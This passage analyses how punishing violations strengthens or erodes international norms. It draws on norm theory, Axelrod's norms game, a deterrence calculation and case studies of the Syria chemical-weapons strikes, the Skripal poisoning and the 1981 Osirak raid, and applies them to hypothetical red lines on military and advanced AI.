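*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for a certain kind of actor. Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of it in the reasons that governments give. In the 1990s, for example, the United States explained why it still needed land mines in South Korea, which it would have had no need to do without a norm against mines.

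Finnemore and Sikkink also describe the life cycle of a norm. Campaigners and a few governments begin by persuading others that some conduct is wrong. Once they have won over a critical mass of states, the norm reaches a tipping point and others adopt it quickly, often to protect their reputation. Eventually states take the norm for granted and stop debating it. The tipping point seldom comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and it also depends on support from the states whose participation is essential to the norm's purpose.

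Enough states support the limit on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia are not among them. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence are still trying to persuade others. Punishing a state before a norm reaches its tipping point is awkward, because the punisher cannot point to a generally accepted rule that the state has broken.

### What punishment can do for a norm

The most obvious benefit is deterrence. Punishment makes a violation less worthwhile for the state that committed it and warns other states that they may be punished too.

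Punishment also shows that other states still regard the act as a violation. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, consider a norm stable as long as states mostly comply with it and describe failures to comply as failures. In their example, if the United States tortures prisoners, the ban on torture may even become stronger, provided that other governments condemn it or the United States itself claims a special exception. Punishment does not have to hurt much to show that states still regard the act as a violation, and a rebuke from many governments may do this better than a costly embargo by one.

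States that respect a limit also need reassurance. The reference article *Norms* (Dal Mastio and Panizza 2026) explains that actors conform when they expect others to comply and to approve of compliance. A government that has given up autonomous weapons may reverse that decision if State A's drones win battles and nobody objects. The dozen states that signed the training limit with State C have even more reason to watch what happens, since each agreed to restrain itself in return for the others' restraint.

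In *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, Panke and Petersohn (2012) treat unpunished violations as the main danger to a norm. As Deitelhoff and Zimmermann summarise their argument, such violations start to erode the norm, which has disappeared when other states no longer call the new practice a violation.

Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, used six case studies to examine why some norms disappear while others only become narrower. Challengers tend to succeed when they are stronger than the norm's defenders. States reinterpret a vague norm more narrowly when its environment is stable, but they abandon a precise norm when its environment is changing, because they cannot reinterpret it to fit. A fixed cap on the computation used to train AI would be a precise rule in a fast-changing field, so it fits the description of a norm that states abandon. States could more easily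 keep a vaguer promise of "human control" over weapons in name while narrowing its meaning.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reject the idea of norm death. They re-examined the norms against mercenaries, torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the norm that states should formally declare war. They argue that each became obsolete, changed form or was replaced by another norm, and that norms can survive even widespread violation because they belong to larger sets of rules. Both sides of this debate can find support in the history of submarine warfare. In 1946 the judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules on sinking merchant ships, but they did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the US Navy had fought the same way in the Pacific.

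The disagreement is partly about what it means for a norm to survive. If governments still affirm a red line but many of them cross it, the norm has survived in Percy and Sandholtz's sense, but it protects few people. Governments can also create a rival norm without arguing for one. Dal Mastio and Panizza cite research by Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, which found that developing, testing and deploying autonomous weapons can shape what states consider appropriate without public debate or a legal text. If State A's critics do nothing for years, its practice may become the standard.

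### How punishment can do harm

Punishment can also weaken a norm by starting a dispute about it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish between two kinds of dispute, or contestation. In disputes over a norm's application, states accept the norm but disagree about what it requires in a particular case. These disputes are normal because drafters cannot foresee every situation, and they often make the rule clearer. In disputes over a norm's validity, states deny that it should bind anyone. When this second kind spreads, violations become more common and fewer governments condemn them.

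When State A claims that its drones comply with humanitarian law, it is partly disputing how the red line applies. It would be disputing the red line's validity if it argued that autonomous weapons are no worse than other weapons and that nobody should ban them. Its critics have an interest in keeping the argument about whether the drones comply. Harsh punishment by a few rivals could give State A a reason to attack the red line itself.

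One of Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's two cases is the moratorium on commercial whaling, which the International Whaling Commission agreed to in 1982. Governments argued at first about how to apply the moratorium, and later about whether a ban was justified at all. Japan left the commission in 2019, after other members had rejected its proposal to resume commercial hunting. It then hunted commercially in its own waters but ended its hunts in the Antarctic.

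The fullest evidence comes from *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023), which compares six norms. It finds that norms are likely to weaken when challengers contest their core claims, but stay robust when challengers contest only their application, unless that dispute becomes permanent. In the four contemporary cases (torture, whaling, the responsibility to protect populations from atrocities, and the duty to prosecute international crimes), disputes shifted from application to core claims because of how states perceived the procedural fairness of international institutions. In the two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade, the challengers' relative power mattered instead.

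The International Criminal Court, which puts the duty to prosecute into practice, shows how complaints about fairness can damage a rule. Until 2016, every investigation it had opened concerned an African country, and several African governments accused it of bias. Burundi left in 2017, after the court had begun to examine violence there. Burundi had a self-interested motive for leaving, but the accusation of bias gave it a more respectable reason to cite.

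A coalition that enforces an AI red line without a mandate is more exposed to this complaint than a court is, because it accuses, judges and punishes by itself. If the United States punished State A for its drones, State A could point out that Washington had opposed a binding ban in Geneva. Other governments might then see the red line as a tool that strong states use against weaker ones. This is an inference from research on institutions, and scholars still disagree about how much fairness matters compared with power. Panke and Petersohn give more weight to the relative strength of the two sides, while later work by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann gives more weight to how firmly institutions support the norm and what kind of dispute it faces.

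Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* argues that disputes about validity are not so harmful, because governments that reject a norm nearly always explain why, which confirms that the norm exists and helps to settle its meaning. That is true, but a norm with a clear meaning can still have few followers.

Punishment can provoke defiance even when the rule is popular. Leaders under foreign pressure can gain support at home by presenting a violation as a matter of national independence, and backing down then does them more political damage than stopping quietly would have. Public threats carry more of this risk than private ones, but private threats do little to reassure anyone else.

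Punishing a violation of one norm may also weaken another. Norm scholars commonly hold that a norm weakens when others accept a violation or stay silent about it. *What is Happening to the Non-Intervention Norm?* (Jose, 2018) applies this view to military punishment. On this view, if a state bombs a country to uphold one rule and others approve, they weaken the ban on using force. Jose saw a similar change after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. Earlier American and Israeli killings of suspected militants had often drawn quick condemnation, but this time even Russia, Germany and the UN responded with support or silence. Jose does not think one event can change a well-established norm, but she worries that repeated exceptions could revive an older norm that let states go to war on their own authority to punish breaches of law.

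### The norms game

Punishing a violation burdens the state that does it, and a state that leaves punishment to others still benefits from the norm. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod built a computer simulation of this problem, the norms game. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt it in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* to check his results.

Twenty simulated players each get chances to break a norm, or "defect". For each chance, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 as the probability that any given other player will see the defection. A player defects if its boldness is greater than this probability. Its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. Both traits start at random values.

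| Event | Who it affects | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting | The defector | +3 |
| Somebody else's defection | Each of the other 19 players | −1 |
| Punishment for defecting | The defector, once for every punisher | −9 |
| Cost of punishing a defector | The punisher | −2 |
| Punishment for letting a defection pass (metanorms game only) | The lenient player | −9 |
| Cost of punishing a lenient player (metanorms game only) | The punisher | −2 |

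After every four rounds, a new generation replaces the old one. Players who scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Random mutations occasionally change the traits.

In Axelrod's game, a defector gains 3 points but expects to lose 17.1 if all the others always punish and each has a 10% chance of seeing the defection. But punishers lose 2 points each time they punish, while players who ignore a defection lose nothing. Vengeful players therefore tend to score lower and leave fewer copies. As vengefulness falls, bold players, who defect more readily, start to score higher. Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations and got three different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm would collapse in the long run. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000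 runs of up to a million generations.

Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which players also punish anyone who sees a defection and lets it pass. They punish these lenient players as readily as they punish defectors. The norm against defecting took hold in all five of his runs. Galan and Izquierdo also found it firmly in place after 100 generations in almost every run, but when they let the simulation continue towards a million generations, the norm usually collapsed.

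The norm collapsed because it had worked so well. When hardly anyone defects, the few remaining defections are ones that others are very unlikely to see. A player who does see one can ignore it with little risk of being punished, because others are just as unlikely to notice the leniency. Vengefulness therefore gradually declines, and by the time players defect more openly, too few of the others are willing to punish them.

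The metanorm's success also depended on Axelrod's exact settings. Galan and Izquierdo divided the payoffs for punishing leniency by ten, which they considered more realistic, since people who scold a latecomer seldom scold colleagues for not joining in. The norm then collapsed quickly, as it did under another, equally plausible way of choosing which players reproduce. When the reward for defecting was raised from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, because more frequent defections gave players more occasions to punish leniency, which kept them vengeful. This depends on the assumption that players who punish defectors also punish the lenient. Without it, players could obey the norm and leave enforcement to others.

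In further research, metanorms failed when modellers split the players into two groups of unequal power, unless a more elaborate system of sanctions supported them. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems*, object that Axelrod's model lets players see one another's private strategies and know of every violation and punishment.

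Unlike these players, governments negotiate, are very unequal, and can persist with a failed policy for decades. The simulation can show where incentives lead, but it cannot predict how long a real norm will last. Something like a metanorm does exist among states. The United States, for example, threatens to penalize foreign banks that deal with certain countries under American sanctions. A coalition that withheld chips from State C might need to put similar pressure on governments that kept selling them, and that pressure would create its own resentments.

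The slow collapse in the simulation is most relevant to the limit on AI in nuclear launch decisions. If no state visibly breaks that limit for decades, governments will have no chance to show that they would punish a violation, and may be unprepared when one is discovered.

### A deterrence calculation

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the willingness to punish. All the numbers are invented. A government expects to gain 10 from crossing a red line, and punishment would cost it 40. Other states will detect the violation with a probability of 0.6. If they detect it, they will establish who was responsible with a probability of 0.7. If they establish that, they will act with a probability of 0.5. The expected penalty is the product of the three probabilities and the cost:

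0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 40 = 8.4

Deterrence fails because the expected penalty is smaller than the gain from the violation, even though the punishment itself would be four times that gain. The table shows the effect of changing other factors.

| Change to the example | Will to act | Net cost of punishment | Expected penalty | Does deterrence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 40 | 8.4 | No |
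| Other states become readier to act | 0.8 | 40 | 13.4 | Yes |
| Other states let an earlier violation pass | 0.3 | 40 | 5.0 | No |
| Other states become readier to act, but the violator's leaders win support at home worth 15 | 0.8 | 25 | 8.4 | No |

Deterrence holds in this example once the will to act reaches about 0.6. It depends on the probabilities the violator believes, so visibly punishing a violation can deter others by raising their estimate of the will to act, while ignoring one lowers that estimate. In the last row, defiance cancels the whole benefit of greater resolve.

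Willingness to punish cannot always deter a violation. Even if punishment were certain once others knew who was responsible, the expected penalty would be 16.8, and a state that valued the violation more than that would still gain from it. A government that thinks superintelligence would decide who dominates the world might value it far more highly. If State C also believes that its rivals are about to exceed the limit, it will count avoiding falling behind as part of its expected gain. Its opponents could threaten a heavier punishment, but countermeasures must remain proportionate, and a threat that looks excessive is harder to believe. They could also improve detection and attribution, which is difficult when the violation takes place inside a data centre.

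The deterrence calculation applies only to governments that obey out of fear. A state that considers the red line right does not weigh the expected penalty, so a norm that most states have internalised needs little deterrence. Most AI red lines have not yet been internalised that widely.

### Signs that a norm is holding

*Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) finds that scholars measure the strength of norms in different ways and often reach competing conclusions. Dal Mastio and Panizza list four indicators from later work by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann: acceptance in treaties and public statements, reactions of third parties, compliance, and implementation in institutions. An observer can check for signs of each in past cases of enforcement.

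The most direct sign of whether punishment strengthened a norm is whether violations recur, either by the punished state or by others. A pause is weak evidence by itself, because the violator may have run out of weapons, won its war or learned to hide its violations better. A few years without violations also prove little, since in Galan and Izquierdo's simulation the norm looked secure after 100 generations but usually collapsed later.

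Violators' statements show whether they still accept the rule. A violator that denies the act or pleads an exception leaves the rule intact, even if it is lying. One that calls the rule illegitimate puts the norm at risk if others repeat the argument. A state that breaks the rule openly and sees no need to explain itself may no longer feel bound by any norm.

Third states' reactions matter because the enforcer's view is already known. *The norm game* (2008) proposes measuring a norm's survival by how many people punish violations instead of how many comply. For states, this means looking at which ones join sanctions, publicly condemn the violator or say nothing. If the enforcer uses force, third states' reactions also affect the ban on force. A government that condemns both the violation and the strike supports both norms, while one that welcomes the strike supports the violated norm but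 somewhat weakens the ban on force.

Institutions usually change more slowly than statements. After a punishment, states may join the relevant treaty, give its inspectors more money and wider powers, or agree on a procedure for the next violation, which suggests that they want to uphold the rule together. Or they may leave the treaty, block its budget or refuse inspections. If they do this while violations stop, the enforcer may have changed one state's behaviour but weakened the system meant to restrain the others.

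## Did the strikes on Syria sustain the ban on chemical weapons?

The missile strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018 are the clearest recent case of governments using force without a mandate to uphold a weapons ban. That ban was much stronger than any AI red line. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also forbids states to make or keep them. Nearly every state has joined the convention, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects its members. Syria had accepted the 1925 protocol but stayed out of the convention until 2013.

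### The threat of 2013 and the disarmament deal

In August 2012, more than a year into Syria's civil war, President Barack Obama warned that moving or using chemical weapons would cross a "red line" for the United States. The first recorded chemical attack came in December. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's forces for the attack and estimated that it killed more than 1,400 people, though other estimates were much lower. Assad's government denied responsibility.

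Obama decided to strike, then hesitated. The British House of Commons voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over his entire chemical arsenal within a week. Russia, Assad's ally, took up the idea, and five days later Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to eliminate the arsenal.

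On 27 September the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to eliminate its chemical weapons by mid-2014 and to give inspectors access to any site. If Syria failed to comply, the Council would impose measures under the enforcement chapter of the UN Charter, but that would take another vote, which Russia could veto.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, the ingredients used to make them. The last of the declared stockpile left the port of Latakia in June 2014. Technicians on the *Cape Ray*, an American ship in the Mediterranean, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material, mostly a sarin precursor. Plants in several Western countries destroyed most of the rest, and the OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that they had finished.

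Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, argued in Good Authority (2017) that the deal removed far more chemical weapons than any military attack would have. He is almost certainly right about the declared stockpile, since Obama had planned only a limited strike. But the threat of force helped produce the deal, because Syria joined the convention to ward off airstrikes, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The United States had no mandate for that threat, but it helped secure one for inspectors. It also helped that Kerry's demand was specific, that outsiders could check most of the result, and that Assad could meet it and stay in power.

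### From sarin to chlorine

Inspectors could not close one gap in the deal, because the convention forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon but lets states keep chlorine, which they need to purify water. Assad's forces could give up their sarin precursors and still have a poison gas that was cheap and easy to obtain.

By April 2014 the Syrian air force was dropping chlorine from helicopters. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) describes how it first packed gas cylinders into barrel bombs and later fitted single industrial canisters with tail fins and small wheels, so that crews could roll them out of the back. Crews often flew at 3,000 metres or more and could barely aim. Most of the chlorine fell on towns that supported the rebels. During a rebel offensive in Idlib province in 2015, the government made 58 chlorine attacks in four months, and only three hit areas the two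 sides were fighting over.

Chlorine kills far fewer people than sarin. Medical workers counted 188 deaths from it over the whole war and treated more than 5,000 injured. Schneider and Lütkefend think the low death tolls were part of its appeal, because chlorine attacks were less likely to make international headlines. They also think the weak response to the first wave in 2014 convinced Assad that Obama's red line had been a way out of the war for the United States. An AI limit on one measurable quantity, such as the computation used in training, could lead to a similar substitution. State C could stay below the cap and make its model more capable by other methods.

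The Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015, run by the UN and the OPCW, that could name those responsible for attacks. In 2016 its investigators blamed the government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one with mustard gas. Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on these findings in February 2017. Price considers it a serious failure that these violations, the first by a member of the convention, went unpunished, and thinks this probably encouraged Assad to continue.

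### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, in Idlib, killed more than 70 people. Three days later, two American warships fired 59 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Shayrat, the air base from which the United States said the attack was launched. The Americans warned Russia beforehand because Russian personnel were at the base. Syrian aircraft were using the base again within about a day.

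The investigators later blamed the government for Khan Shaykhun as well. Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate, which expired in November 2017. When chlorine killed at least 43 people in Douma, the last rebel-held town near Damascus, on 7 April 2018, no international body had the authority to identify the attacker.

The United States, Britain and France struck Syria a week after the Douma attack. Their missiles hit a research centre in Damascus and two storage sites west of Homs, which the three governments linked to the chemical weapons programme. The Pentagon counted 105 missiles, while Russia counted 103 and claimed that Syria had shot down most of them. An OPCW team had just arrived in Syria to investigate the attack. In January 2023, almost five years later, the OPCW concluded that the Syrian air force was responsible.

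### What happened to the attacks

*Nowhere to Hide* is based on the most detailed record of chemical attacks in the war, compiled at the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a research institute in Berlin. The study reviewed 498 reports and accepted 336, requiring at least one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones for each. It attributed about 98% of the accepted incidents to the government and the rest to the Islamic State group.

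The number of chemical attacks recorded in Syria depends on what counts as one incident. Lütkefend and Schneider (2020), in *Methodology*, suggest treating munitions that land within 1,000 metres and two hours of one another as a single incident, and they merge possible attacks when the evidence is unclear. A single chlorine canister therefore counts as much as a salvo of sarin rockets. Early figures are probably too low because reporting was haphazard before the Ghouta attack.

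The list of incidents in *Nowhere to Hide* gives the following totals for the government.

| Period | Incidents | Average per month | Incidents with sarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 to 21 August 2013 (Ghouta) | 35 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 22 August 2013 to 6 April 2017 | 252 | 5.8 | 7 |
| 7 April 2017 (first strike) to 7 April 2018 (Douma) | 41 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 8 April 2018 to 18 January 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

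The attacks almost stopped after Ghouta, while American missile strikes were expected and then while the deal was under way. The list contains two incidents in the following week and then none for nearly four months. Attacks resumed in late December and became more frequent than before, but sarin became rare. So the threat and the deal together brought a short pause and a lasting shift to a less deadly weapon, but did not end the use of chemical weapons.

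The number of attacks also fell after the 2017 strike. The government was responsible for 62 incidents in the year before it and 41 in the year that began that day, including two on the day itself. But 33 of the 62 took place in and around Aleppo, where the army had defeated the rebels in December 2016, months before the strike. Outside Aleppo the number rose from 29 to 40.

The Syrian government had used sarin three times in the two weeks before the strike. The list includes no sarin attacks after it, although the agent is unknown in 15 of the later incidents. A government trying to work out which chemical attacks the United States would punish could infer from this episode that sarin was too risky but chlorine was still tolerated.

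### Deterrence or the end of the battles?

Schneider and Lütkefend concluded in February 2019 that each round of strikes had restored deterrence, because there had been no new sarin attacks since 2017 and no chlorine attacks since 2018. But their own evidence also fits another explanation, that the attacks stopped because the major battles did. They found that chemical attacks rose with the major battles of the war, in Hama in 2014, Idlib in 2015, Aleppo in 2016 and Eastern Ghouta in 2018. Douma surrendered the day after the chlorine attack there, six days before the 2018 strikes. By the end of July the army had also retaken the south-west, and in September Russia and Turkey agreed on a buffer zone around Idlib, the last large rebel area.

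The government's attack on Idlib in 2019 and early 2020 is a test of the two explanations. The fighting drove around a million people from their homes. If chemical attacks simply followed battles, there should have been dozens, but the United States accused Assad's forces of only one, with chlorine, in May 2019. The low number is the best evidence that the 2018 strikes changed Assad's conduct.

This evidence is not conclusive, because the Syrian government's military position had changed. In 2015 it was losing Idlib and punished towns it could not hold. By 2019 it was advancing with heavy Russian air support and had less need of gas. The United States answered the May 2019 attack with sanctions and no missiles, so the promise to strike after any use of chemical weapons lasted little more than a year. In 2020 GPPi itself wrote that, despite two rounds of strikes, other states still struggled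 to curb repeated use in Syria.

Physical damage can hardly explain the change, because the 2018 strikes hit laboratories and stores, while the chlorine attacks depended on industrial gas canisters and a small number of transport helicopters. Analysts at the defence publisher Jane's estimated that only 10 to 15 of the helicopters were still working in July 2018. Schneider and Lütkefend urged Western governments to make the helicopters the priority in any future strike. Destroying them would also have reduced the far deadlier conventional bombing. Their reasoning about the helicopters is sound, but a campaign to ground Assad's air force would have been intervention in the war, which all three governments denied they intended.

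### What inspectors found after Assad

The OPCW suspected for years that Syria had not declared everything, but it could prove little while Assad remained in power. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, Israel bombed weapons sites across the country, including some it suspected of holding chemical weapons. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, warned that such strikes could spread contamination and destroy evidence.

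Syria's new government has let inspectors in, and they had visited more than 20 sites by the time Military Times published *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). Assad had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now suspects that more than 100 others were connected to the programme. In May 2026 inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including aerial bombs of the type used at Khan Shaykhun and rockets of the type used at Ghouta.

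*How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Abdulghany, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of a Syrian human rights group, puts the find at more than 70 munitions, along with sarin precursors and mixing equipment. Inspectors also found hexamine, a stabiliser that had helped link Assad's forces to earlier sarin attacks. Abdulghany calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. According to AWP's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*, Arias was more restrained, saying the finds confirmed that the old government had withheld information. Syria has arrested 18 people over the programme, including senior officers.

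Syria's state news agency reported that in August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first such step since 2014 (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). In early November, inspectors identified more equipment that they believe served to make or use chemical weapons.

These finds show that the 2013 deal achieved less than it seemed to, though calling it a fraud overstates the failure. Dozens of hidden munitions are a small amount compared with the 1,300 tonnes Syria declared, but very little sarin can kill a town's inhabitants. The finds also matter for judging the effect of the 2017 strike, because suitable bombs and some precursors were still in Syria when Assad fell. His forces may therefore have been able to make sarin after Khan Shaykhun and chosen not to. Nobody has yet published evidence that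 the material was still usable, but the captured documents, of which the government has handed over more than 100,000, may settle the question.

### Did the norm hold?

Everyone accused of using chemical weapons in Syria, including the Islamic State group, denied it and blamed someone else. Price took this as a sign that the norm was sound, since nobody argued that such weapons were acceptable. In the terms of the last section, the accused disputed the facts but not the validity of the ban. The strikes did not change that. Russia called them aggression while insisting that Syria had no chemical weapons.

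The denials also did harm by turning every finding into a dispute about the investigators. In June 2018 Britain persuaded the convention's members to give the OPCW the power to identify attackers, replacing the investigation that Russia had vetoed. The vote was 82 to 24, in an organisation that usually decides by consensus. The new team attributed three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017 to the Syrian air force, then one at Saraqeb in February 2018, and later the one at Douma. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The strikes may have helped create the pressure to give the OPCW its new power, but so did a poisoning in England a month before Douma, and there is no evidence to separate their effects.

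Funding is the weaker part of the record. The OPCW must still report every month under the 2013 decision (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026). In October 2026 its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that it might have to curtail core activities, including its work in Syria. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* attributes this mainly to late dues from members, above all the United States, which fired most of the missiles in the strikes on Syria.

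Other governments and groups kept using chemical agents. North Korean agents killed their leader's half-brother with the nerve agent VX in Malaysia in February 2017. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions after concluding that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons the year before. Price's prediction that Syria's use of chemical weapons would not lead many others to follow has held up to the extent that no state has returned to large-scale gas warfare. It is hard to credit the strikes with this, because he made the prediction just after the first strikes and based it on the strength of the taboo.

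### The legal dispute

The strikes did not fit any exception to the ban on force. Syria had not attacked the United States, Britain or France, it had not consented, and the Security Council had not authorised the strikes. The United States gave no legal justification for its 2017 strike, citing its national security interest instead, while Britain published a legal justification for the 2018 strikes.

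Britain argued that international law permits any state, exceptionally, to use force to relieve overwhelming humanitarian suffering. It set three conditions:

1. There must be convincing evidence, generally accepted by the international community, of extreme distress on a large scale that needs urgent relief.
2. It must be objectively clear that lives cannot be saved without force.
3. The force must be necessary and proportionate to that aim, and strictly limited in time and scope.

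The strikes fit the second and third conditions poorly. Douma had already surrendered, so the missiles could not relieve anyone there. They could only discourage later attacks elsewhere, and force meant to punish a past attack and deter future ones looks much like an armed reprisal, which international law forbids. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, seems to have recognized this problem, because she told the Council that the allies had not acted in revenge or punishment.

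On the day of the strikes, Russia asked the Security Council to condemn them. Its draft resolution failed, with Russia, Bolivia and China voting for it, eight members voting against, and Equatorial Guinea, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Peru abstaining. The three states that had fired the missiles could have vetoed it anyway, but the count still matters politically because Kuwait, Côte d'Ivoire and Sweden voted against condemning an attack that plainly had no mandate.

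Michael Scharf, an American professor of international law, thinks this response may have changed the law. He argues that customary law can change very quickly when states face a new technology or a moral outrage, and he calls such a change a "Grotian moment", after the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. NATO members avoided making a legal claim for their 1999 intervention in Kosovo, and several insisted that it set no precedent. In 2018, by contrast, three states struck limited targets together, and all three said the law allowed it. Scharf counts more than 70 countries that expressed a view. Besides the three that took part, 38 approved in words such as "justified" or "necessary and appropriate", and only 11 said outright that force for humanitarian ends needs the Council's authority. He treats the silence of the others as acquiescence.

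His critics reply that approval is not the legal belief that customary law requires. A government can welcome a strike, or say that it understands one, while believing it unlawful. Germany's government called the strikes necessary and appropriate, but within days its parliament's research service concluded that they had violated international law. The Dutch government expressed understanding for the strikes, and an expert group it later consulted found no legal basis for humanitarian intervention without a mandate.

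The silence of the remaining states proves little either. Silence can amount to consent when states have a clear legal claim to respond to, but only Britain set out a doctrine. France appealed to the principles and values of the Charter. Haley told the Council that the allies had worked "in lock step", and Scharf reads this as implicit support for Britain's theory, though he admits she may have meant the targets or the timing. In 2000 the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 100 developing countries, declared that the "so-called right" of humanitarian intervention had no basis in the Charter, and it has never withdrawn that declaration. Most lawyers also regard the core of the ban on force as a peremptory norm, which states can change only by accepting a new rule of the same rank.

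The critics have the better case. Scharf himself warns that it is easy to see a turning point that is not there, and states have not since treated the British doctrine as settled law. The reaction to the strikes does suggest that many governments will tolerate a brief, narrow attack in defence of a ban they all accept. Expecting similar tolerance for an attack over an AI red line would be risky, because states have not agreed on the ban. Even Britain's doctrine would not justify intervention against State B or State C, because connecting a computer to a launch system or training a forbidden model does not in itself cause a humanitarian catastrophe. It might justify intervention against State A if that state's drones were killing civilians on a large scale, but the justification would then be the killing, regardless of the weapon used.

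### Punishment without missiles

On 4 March 2018, a month before Douma, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter were poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury. Britain identified it as a Novichok, one of a group of agents developed by Soviet chemists, and accused Russian military intelligence. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, and Russia denied involvement. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent.

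Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats, and more than two dozen other countries also expelled Russians. The United States expelled 60 and closed the Russian consulate in Seattle. These measures were retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. Russia expelled a similar number of diplomats in return. The United States later imposed sanctions, restricting exports of sensitive goods in August 2018 and limiting American banks' lending to the Russian state a year after that. The European Union created a separate sanctions list for chemical weapons, and in January 2019 it listed four Russian intelligence officers and five Syrians.

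Natasha Lander, in RAND's *A Norm in Crisis* (2018), judged that expulsions sent an important symbolic message but had not been severe enough to deter further use. She wrote six weeks after the poisoning, before most of the sanctions and too early to know how Russia would respond. Later events support her judgment. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia, and laboratories in several countries and the OPCW found a Novichok-type nerve agent in his body. The European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on senior Russian officials and a chemical research institute, and Russia again denied the accusations.

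The response to Salisbury did improve the rules. In November 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to its list of the most strictly controlled chemicals. This was the first extension of the list, and they agreed to it by consensus, with Russia taking part. Unlike the strikes on Syria, expelling diplomats did not weaken the ban on the use of force.

Russia's conduct in Ukraine is a harder test for both methods. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian soldiers, and of firing riot-control gas into trenches, which the convention also forbids in war. OPCW laboratories have since found riot-control gas in samples from the front. Russia denies this too. Western governments imposed more sanctions but never suggested missile strikes on Russian chemical sites. Syria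 could not retaliate against the countries that bombed it, but Russia has nuclear weapons. So do the United States and China, the two states most able to cross a red line on advanced AI.

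## What did attacks on nuclear programmes do to the norm against proliferation?

Nuclear weapons make a state hard to punish, so governments that fear a new nuclear power have a reason to act before it has a bomb. Israel has bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran without a mandate, and the United States joined it in bombing those in Iran. The rule against proliferation is in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers, the same five that hold vetoes in the Security Council. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, meaning inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A party can leave on three months' notice. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined.

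An attack can delay the programme it hits, deter other states from starting one, and change how far governments trust the treaty and its inspectors. It can succeed in one respect and fail in the others.

### Osirak, 1981

Iraq belonged to the NPT from the start, but its leaders were considering a bomb by 1971, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005). They asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but agreed in 1975 to supply Osirak, a research reactor less suited to making plutonium. That September Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly described the purchase as the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

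On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel called the raid self-defence. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel argued that the reactor served a secret weapons programme, and that it had to strike before the reactor started running because a later attack could cause a meltdown.

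Twelve days later all 15 members of the Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. *Resolution 487 (1981)* noted that Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, that the IAEA had found those safeguards satisfactory, and that Israel had not joined the treaty. It called the attack a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, declared Iraq entitled to redress and asked Israel to open its own facilities to inspection. But the Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel has never complied with the request.

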